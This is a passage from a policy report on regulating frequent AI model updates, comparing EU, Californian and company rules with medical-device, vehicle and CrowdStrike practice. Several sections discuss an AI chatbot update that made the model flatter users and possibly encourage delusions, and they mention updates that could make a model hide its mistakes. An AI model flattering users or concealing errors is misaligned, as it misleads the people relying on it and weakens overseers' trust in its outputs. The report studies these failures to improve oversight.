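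The most detailed rules on updates are in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code, a developer must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report before putting a model on the market, justifying why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this justification. Examples include a material change in the model's capabilities, its propensities (how it tends to behave) or its affordances (such as the tools it can use).

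If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before the change reaches the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's safety chapter far more demanding than current industry practice.

The Code also requires a developer to send an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one is due within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. This rule matters most for developers that release rarely. In the release table at the start, every successor arrived within 84 days of the model before it, so few models would still be among their company's most capable after six months.

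The appendices to the *Code of Practice* give at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most tests of systemic risk (Zacherl, 2025, unofficial online edition). A developer that made a material change every two weeks, or 10 business days, would always have about two sets of tests under way. It may reuse earlier results that still apply, which should shorten the work for a small update.

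Other deadlines in the Code are long compared with the time some versions stay current. With the AI Office's agreement, a developer can deliver its full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one. GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days, so a full report could arrive two weeks after the model it describes had been replaced. A developer can also ask outside testers to withhold their findings for up to 30 business days. That is about six weeks, as long as Opus 4.7 was the newest Opus.

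### Companies' own rules

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began releasing HH. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It said it had therefore built automated tests that could keep up with more frequent updates, and that experts would continue to check whether those tests measured the right things.

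This answer is reasonable for risks that OpenAI already knows how to measure. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A risk qualifies only if, among other things, its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The same revision moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to other policies, including the Model Spec. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no launch test for it, so running its automated tests more often would not have helped.

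The framework also makes it clearer who is responsible for a decision. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. An outsider can't assume that a change in ChatGPT's tone goes through the same process.

In May 2026, the company published a second document to explain how it meets the new laws, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. For models covered by the EU's Act, OpenAI promises to update its Model Report when something has materially undermined the case that the risks are acceptable. Its wording follows the Code closely but differs in ways that matter for updates:

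- The Code requires a new report every six months unless an exception applies. OpenAI promises to decide every six months whether an update is necessary.
- The Code excuses a developer if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. OpenAI mentions only capabilities, and considers an update unnecessary if they haven't materially changed.
- The Code requires the new report before a deliberate material change goes on the market. OpenAI promises to update the report after a risk assessment, but doesn't state that this will happen before release.

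OpenAI describes the document as a public summary of its EU framework, so the full text may be stricter. The omission of propensities still matters, because an update can make a model flatter users or hide its mistakes without making it more capable.

The document is also OpenAI's official safety framework under SB 53, but it gives no criteria for when a model counts as "substantially modified". Its closest rule, on updating reports, applies only to models covered by the EU's Act. OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for instance when it releases an updated model, but this wording doesn't commit it to running them.

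METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' policies and found that nine had rules on when or how often to test models, while those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA had none. Anthropic's policy at the time, version 2.2, called for a full assessment once a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 called for an assessment when a new model was first released, and again for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

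Anthropic's time limit is useful because it catches small improvements that add up, even if no single update is large enough to set off a trigger. But both companies' triggers depended on a model becoming more capable, so neither was designed to catch a model that had become less honest.

### Would the GPT-4o update have triggered a new report?

Only the Preparedness Framework was in force when OpenAI launched HH. The table assumes the other rules were also in force and covered GPT-4o.

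| Rule | Date | What triggers a new report or assessment | Would HH have triggered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Revised 15 April 2025 | A new frontier model | No |
| Code of Practice | Published 10 July 2025 | A material change that undermines the case for acceptable risk | Perhaps |
| EU AI Act | New models from 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Documentation must stay current, and systemic risks need continuing assessment | Documentation, yes; a new risk assessment, perhaps |
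| SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A new or "substantially modified" model | Probably not |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Much the same as the Code, but with less emphasis on behaviour | Probably not before launch |

OpenAI had expected the change to be "fairly subtle", so it would hardly have called the model substantially modified under SB 53. Even if it had, the required summaries would have covered catastrophic risks, not flattery. The published report would at least have told users that they had a new version, because it would have given the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

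The answer under the Code depends partly on what counts as a systemic risk. "Harmful manipulation", one of the four risks that every developer has to assess, means strategically distorting what people believe or do. GPT-4o's flattery was apparently an accident, so it fits this definition poorly. But developers also have to consider other possible risks, and the Code's examples include risks to public mental health. A regulator could reasonably argue that a flattering chatbot with 500 million users poses such a risk.

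It also depends on what OpenAI knew. If its testers felt only vague unease, as the company says, OpenAI may not have had reasonable grounds to think the risk had changed. If they had already identified the sycophancy, as the newspaper reported, OpenAI would have had a much weaker excuse for launching without a new assessment.

Most of these rules require extra scrutiny when a developer expects an important change, but the GPT-4o update did harm because OpenAI didn't expect one. A rule that required a short set of behavioural tests for every update to the weights wouldn't rely on the developer's prediction, although the tests would have caught the problem with the GPT-4o update only if they had measured sycophancy.

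The Code's rules on incidents could connect an injury to a version of a model even if nobody had thought the update important. A developer has to report to the AI Office within 10 days of learning that its model's involvement led to a death, or within 15 days for serious harm to somebody's mental or physical health. The report has to identify the model and the chain of events, and include an analysis of the cause once the developer has one. SB 53 has no equivalent for most individual deaths, because its definition of a critical incident requires a catastrophe, a loss of control or stolen weights.

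An injured user might still learn nothing from these reports. The EU treats them as confidential, and California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The records may help a regulator hold the company to account, but a family would probably need a court order to see them.

### Splitting changes to avoid a report

If a rule applies only to material changes, a developer may be tempted to split a large change into small ones. If the developer compares each version only with the one before it, as in bio-creep, each change may be too minor to require a new report, even when the combined change would require one.

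The Code guards fairly well against small updates adding up to a large unreported change. A developer has to check whether the justification in its latest report still holds, so all changes since that report count together. SB 53 refers only to a substantially modified version of "an existing frontier model", without specifying which earlier version to compare it with. A company could remove the doubt by stating in its framework that it compares each update with the last version it reported on.

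The Code also limits the exemption for models that are similarly safe. A developer must compare the new model with one that has been through the full assessment, which should prevent a long chain of models that are each slightly less safe than the last. But the Code also accepts comparisons with models released before July 2025, unless there is reason to think their risks are unacceptable. OpenAI could perhaps have compared HH with GG, which was already too flattering.

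Strict rules on updates can lead developers to combine changes. If every material update needs four weeks of tests and a new report, a developer can save money by combining six updates into one. The public would then have one well-documented version to examine, but the cause of any fault would be harder to find. Medical device regulators have tried to avoid this by approving some planned changes in advance.

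A large number of reports could also overwhelm the people who have to read them. If ten companies each made one material update a month, the AI Office would receive 120 revised reports a year on top of those for new models. The office can demand access to a model, ask for its withdrawal in serious cases, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR. But it prefers to start with informal technical discussions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030.

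### When small updates are easier to trace

Frequent updates can also make responsibility clearer. Suppose a developer announces a changed system prompt on 3 March, a new tool on 10 March and new weights on 17 March. If complaints begin on 11 March, outsiders have good reason to suspect the tool. If the developer had released all three changes together, only its own engineers could have separated their effects.

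This works only if developers publish the notes, and their record is uneven. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its apps and announced the lower reasoning effort in Claude Code when it made the change. OpenAI announced its accidental cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time only when it restored the setting, and its launch notes for new styles have not warned of behavioural risks. Paixão and colleagues found explanations for fewer than half of the instruction changes they studied in open coding agents.

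Even an honest note about an update describes only what the developer meant it to do. A note about the change that caused Claude Code's memory bug would have described faster, cheaper sessions, because that was the purpose of the change. The note's date would still have been useful, since users could have compared it with the day the memory problems began.

Public notice doesn't guarantee a quick remedy, either. Anthropic left the announced change to Claude Code's reasoning effort in place for 34 days, while OpenAI corrected its unannounced mistake after 25 days. But the announcement made clear that Anthropic had chosen the lower setting, so users could dispute the decision without first having to prove that anything had changed.

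Readers can miss important notes when there are too many. Few people would read 494 of them for Claude Code, but a list limited to changes in how the model behaves would be much shorter. The Code already requires developers to give every revised Model Report a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed. Publishing those three items would take little work and rarely reveal a trade secret. Developers could also show users a version number with each reply, so a saved conversation would show which version of the model wrote each one.

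Written records are limited because nobody can use them to test how a model would answer a new question. The Code requires developers to keep old versions of a model's documentation for ten years but allows them to delete the weights. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models. One copy of a trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes about two terabytes, so a year of weekly versions would need only about 104 terabytes. If a developer also kept the matching system prompts and software, a court-appointed expert could run the version that an injured person had used and test how often it gave the same kind of answer.

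## How do medicine, cars and security software handle frequent updates?

Makers of medical devices, cars and security software also change products that people are already using, and a bad update can injure somebody or shut down a hospital. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has written rules for updates to medical devices, and the United Nations has done so for vehicles. In security software, the clearest lessons come from July 2024, when one small update crashed millions of computers.

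### Approving changes to a medical device in advance

A company that sells an AI medical device in the US has traditionally had to send the FDA a new application for each significant change, which gives it a reason to save changes up or avoid them. It can now submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with its application for the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance, a plan should contain:

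- a description of the changes the maker intends to make
- the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them
- an assessment of the effects they may have

Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. Other changes may need a new application, and the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding which ones do, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. A plan doesn't give the maker blanket permission to let a model keep learning on its own, sell it for a new purpose or replace it, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

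IMVARIA, a company in California, has used a plan to update Fibresolve. This software analyses chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that is hard to tell apart from more than 200 other diseases. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. IMVARIA made only this one planned change. If the extra information is missing, the software uses the first version.

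The plan set the criteria for passing before IMVARIA ran the test. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original and show that neither its sensitivity nor its specificity had fallen by 10 percentage points or more. On the same 300 patients, sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%, though gains this small could be due to chance.

The published figures imply that the new version corrected the old version's errors on eight patients and introduced errors on two others. Those two new errors give a negative flip rate of 0.9%, compared with 29.3% on hard multiple-choice questions when Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5. The tasks are very different, but a narrow change to single-purpose software can evidently preserve nearly all of its correct answers.

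The test has some weaknesses. A 10-point margin is generous, since 83 of the patients had the disease and a 10-point fall would mean missing about eight more of them. The plan requires a comparison with the version the FDA originally authorised, which stops a series of small losses from adding up as they do in bio-creep. But IMVARIA, whose staff helped write the study, tested the update on the same patients as the original. If it keeps reusing them, it may gradually fit the software to those 300 people.

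Few AI medical devices have a predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found one for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices in 2024, and Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* found them for 30 of 295 in 2025. Those two counts total 58 plans, more than the 43 found across all three years, so the researchers must have counted differently. In every count, most devices had no plan.

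The reasons for the low figure are unclear, though part of the explanation is that the FDA authorised the first of these plans only in the third quarter of 2023. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that Dabek and colleagues thought makers of varying experience could get a plan authorised, and concluded that some barrier other than experience remained.

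Under the European Union's current rules, updating a medical device may require a new assessment, and the cost often leads makers to sell devices whose AI model stays fixed, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. The reform would introduce plans like the FDA's, under which regulators approve planned updates in advance.

### Keeping a car safe when an update fails

In many countries, vehicle makers can't sell a model until it has *type approval*, an official finding that it meets the safety rules. An update can change the vehicle after approval. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) addresses this problem in *UN Regulation No 156*, in force since January 2021.

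A carmaker gives the approved software in each system an identification number, known as an RXSWIN, and must be able to show at any time which software versions the number covers, according to itemis' *UNECE R156*. UL Solutions' *Software Update Management System* explains that an inspector can read the number from the vehicle itself. A crash investigator therefore starts with much better information than someone investigating a chatbot's reply, because chatbot users normally can't see which version they were using.

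Before releasing an update, a carmaker must assess whether it affects the existing approval. The carmaker may need to have the approval extended if it rewrites the software that controls braking, but if it rearranges the menus of the music player, it can probably record its assessment and send the update out. The rule covers updates installed in a workshop as well as those sent over the air.

The carmaker makes this judgement itself, much as an AI developer decides under California's law whether it has substantially modified a model. But a carmaker also needs a certificate for its update management system, so an authority has examined its method first. Carmakers may have to revise these systems to meet a newer series of requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025).

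For over-the-air updates, the regulation also allows a car to start installing an update only if it has enough power to finish. If the update fails or stops partway, the car must either return to its previous software or remain in a safe state, according to *Noticed that the operation of SUMS is not easy* (2021), a blog post on the regulation's clauses. itemis describes a stricter rule, that a failed update must not leave the vehicle unusable. The two rules can conflict because a car that won't start is in a safe state but can't take someone to a hospital.

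These protections apply when an update fails to install. They help much less when an update installs correctly but makes the car behave badly. The maker has to prevent that through its assessment and tests. The CrowdStrike update also installed correctly and then caused problems.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which monitors its customers' computers for attacks. In July 2024 the company had two ways of updating the sensor, the part of Falcon that runs on each computer.

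| | Full sensor release | Rapid Response Content |
|---|---|---|
| What it contains | Program code | Settings that tell the program what to look for |
| How often | Less often | 10 to 12 times a day |
| Checks before release | Automated and manual tests, stress tests and Microsoft certification | An automated check, with a stress test when CrowdStrike introduced a new type of setting |
| Rollout | CrowdStrike's staff, then early adopters, then everyone | Everyone at once |
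| Customers' choice | The latest version, or one or two versions older | None |

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out new settings for detecting a method of attack on Windows. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), these settings required the sensor to examine a 21st input, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The sensor therefore read memory beyond the end of the list of inputs, and Windows crashed.

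The mismatch had existed since February, when CrowdStrike released the sensor version that introduced this type of setting. The company's tests had missed it because every test accepted any 21st value, so the sensor never had to read one. Four earlier updates of the same type had worked for the same reason. The automated check also missed it because it was designed on the assumption that the sensor would supply all 21 values.

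Both kinds of update therefore contributed to the outage. A large, heavily tested release contained a hidden fault, and a small update exposed it 142 days later. Slower sensor releases would not have helped unless CrowdStrike had also tested the last position on the list.

CrowdStrike withdrew the settings after 78 minutes. By then, they had affected about 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices ran critical services. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and some emergency call centres lost their systems. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing (2024), Representative Eric Swalwell cited an insurer's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

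Withdrawing the update protected computers that hadn't yet received it but didn't repair the ones that had crashed. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can watch the whole machine and attackers can't easily switch it off. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that kernel code can't fail and restart like an ordinary application. Many computers crashed every time they started up, before they could download the corrected file.

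CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart the crashed machines on a wired network, which might connect quickly enough to fetch the replacement file. If that failed, someone had to delete the faulty file by hand, which could require a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. CrowdStrike introduced an automated repair on 22 July, and about 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July. The company had withdrawn the faulty update in just over an hour, but some customers waited ten days or more for a working computer.

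Meyers (2024), in *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, told the hearing that CrowdStrike had gone a decade without such an incident. At 11 updates a day, that would be about 40,000 updates. By the rule of three, which puts a likely upper limit on the risk of an event that hasn't happened yet, this record shows only that the risk was probably below about one in 13,000 per update. At 4,000 updates a year, a risk of one in 13,000 would still produce such an incident about every three years.

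### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and made the sensor check how many values it has before reading one. It also made broader changes:

- It tests every position on the list with specific values, and tests each new set of settings in the software that will read it.
- It releases settings in stages, starting inside the company, and collects data at each stage before going further.
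- Customers can choose to receive settings early, at general release, later or not at all.
- Two outside firms are reviewing its code and the way it releases updates.

The staged rollout probably matters most, because a crash is obvious within minutes. If CrowdStrike had sent the settings to 1% of the affected machines first, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

The changes also have a drawback. CrowdStrike sends settings so often because attackers keep inventing new methods, and Meyers warned that customers who wait will lack the latest protection. He said CrowdStrike can't override a customer's decision to wait, even in an emergency. A hospital might reasonably take new settings early on a few test machines and later on the computers in its operating theatres.

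These ideas were not new. Swalwell pointed out that another security company, Symantec, had crashed its customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec responded by releasing updates gradually, building an automatic rollback and moving code out of the kernel. CrowdStrike already used staged rollouts for its own sensor releases but had not applied them to settings updates. In September 2024, Microsoft met with security companies to discuss sharing safe ways to release updates, according to its *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024).

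### Sorting changes by risk

All three fields sort changes before making them, so that small ones can go out quickly and risky ones get more scrutiny. The FDA sorts changes by whether they fall within the authorised plan, and the vehicle rules sort updates by whether they affect an approval. CrowdStrike sorted its changes by whether they contained code, which was a poor guide to risk because settings updates without code still controlled code that could crash the whole machine.

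An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by testing a system prompt change less than new weights because a prompt is so easy to change. A single line that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt to limit the length of its replies made the tool worse at its work. Developers should instead sort changes by how much harm they could do if they went wrong, which would put a new line in every user's prompt in the riskier group.

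Setting the tests in advance also makes it harder to excuse a disappointing result. IMVARIA could not look at the figures and then decide that an 11-point fall was acceptable. OpenAI had no comparable rule for handling its testers' doubts about GPT-4o in April 2025. Such a rule might have required it to investigate those doubts before release.

The fields differ more in how they limit the damage from a bad update that passes its tests. CrowdStrike now relies on a staged rollout, and Microsoft uses one for the drivers it distributes through Windows Update. Regulation 156 and Fibresolve's design rely more on keeping the old version ready. A chatbot's developer can do both and has an easier job than CrowdStrike, because the model runs on the developer's own computers, so nobody has to visit a user's machine to roll back an update.

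### Why a chatbot is harder to plan for

Fibresolve looks for one disease, and its maker, IMVARIA, can list the ways it can fail: it can miss the disease or report it in somebody who doesn't have it. IMVARIA could also check the answers against tissue samples, which surgeons had taken from 94.7% of the patients. An assessment of a chatbot update's possible effects would have to cover homework, legal questions, companionship and thousands of other uses, often with no agreed right answer.

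*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that a plan covers only changes the maker can anticipate when applying, and that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate theirs. A chatbot's developer would have to predict both its changes and their side effects. For example, the researchers who trained models to be warmer would have had little reason to list more mistakes about medicine as a likely result.

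If OpenAI had needed an approved plan for GPT-4o at the start of 2025, the plan would probably have listed the launch tests OpenAI already ran, which didn't cover sycophancy. The April update could have passed all those tests and been released with a regulator's approval, which might have made the company more confident in it.

Chatbot faults can also take much longer to notice. CrowdStrike knew within 78 minutes that something was wrong because computers had stopped working, but a chatbot that flatters its users causes no such obvious failure. Waiting an hour or a day between steps of a staged rollout would leave enough time to catch a crash, but might not reveal that a model was encouraging somebody's delusions.

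Parts of the approach would still work. A developer can describe many changes to the harness in advance, such as a tighter limit on which files an agent may open, and test them much as CrowdStrike now tests its settings. It can also list the behaviours it already worries about and limit how much each may worsen. For example, it could reject any update that lowers the rate at which the model refers suicidal users to outside help by more than 1 percentage point. These limits would protect users only from the faults on the list, so the developer would have to add to it whenever a new fault appeared.

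A plan could also limit how a developer trains its model, which is easier to specify than everything the model might do afterwards. If a plan had listed the rewards OpenAI could use in routine updates, the April update would have needed a full review because it added a new reward based on users' ratings, even though nobody had written a test for flattery. The reviewers would still have had to work out what could go wrong, but they would have known which change to examine.
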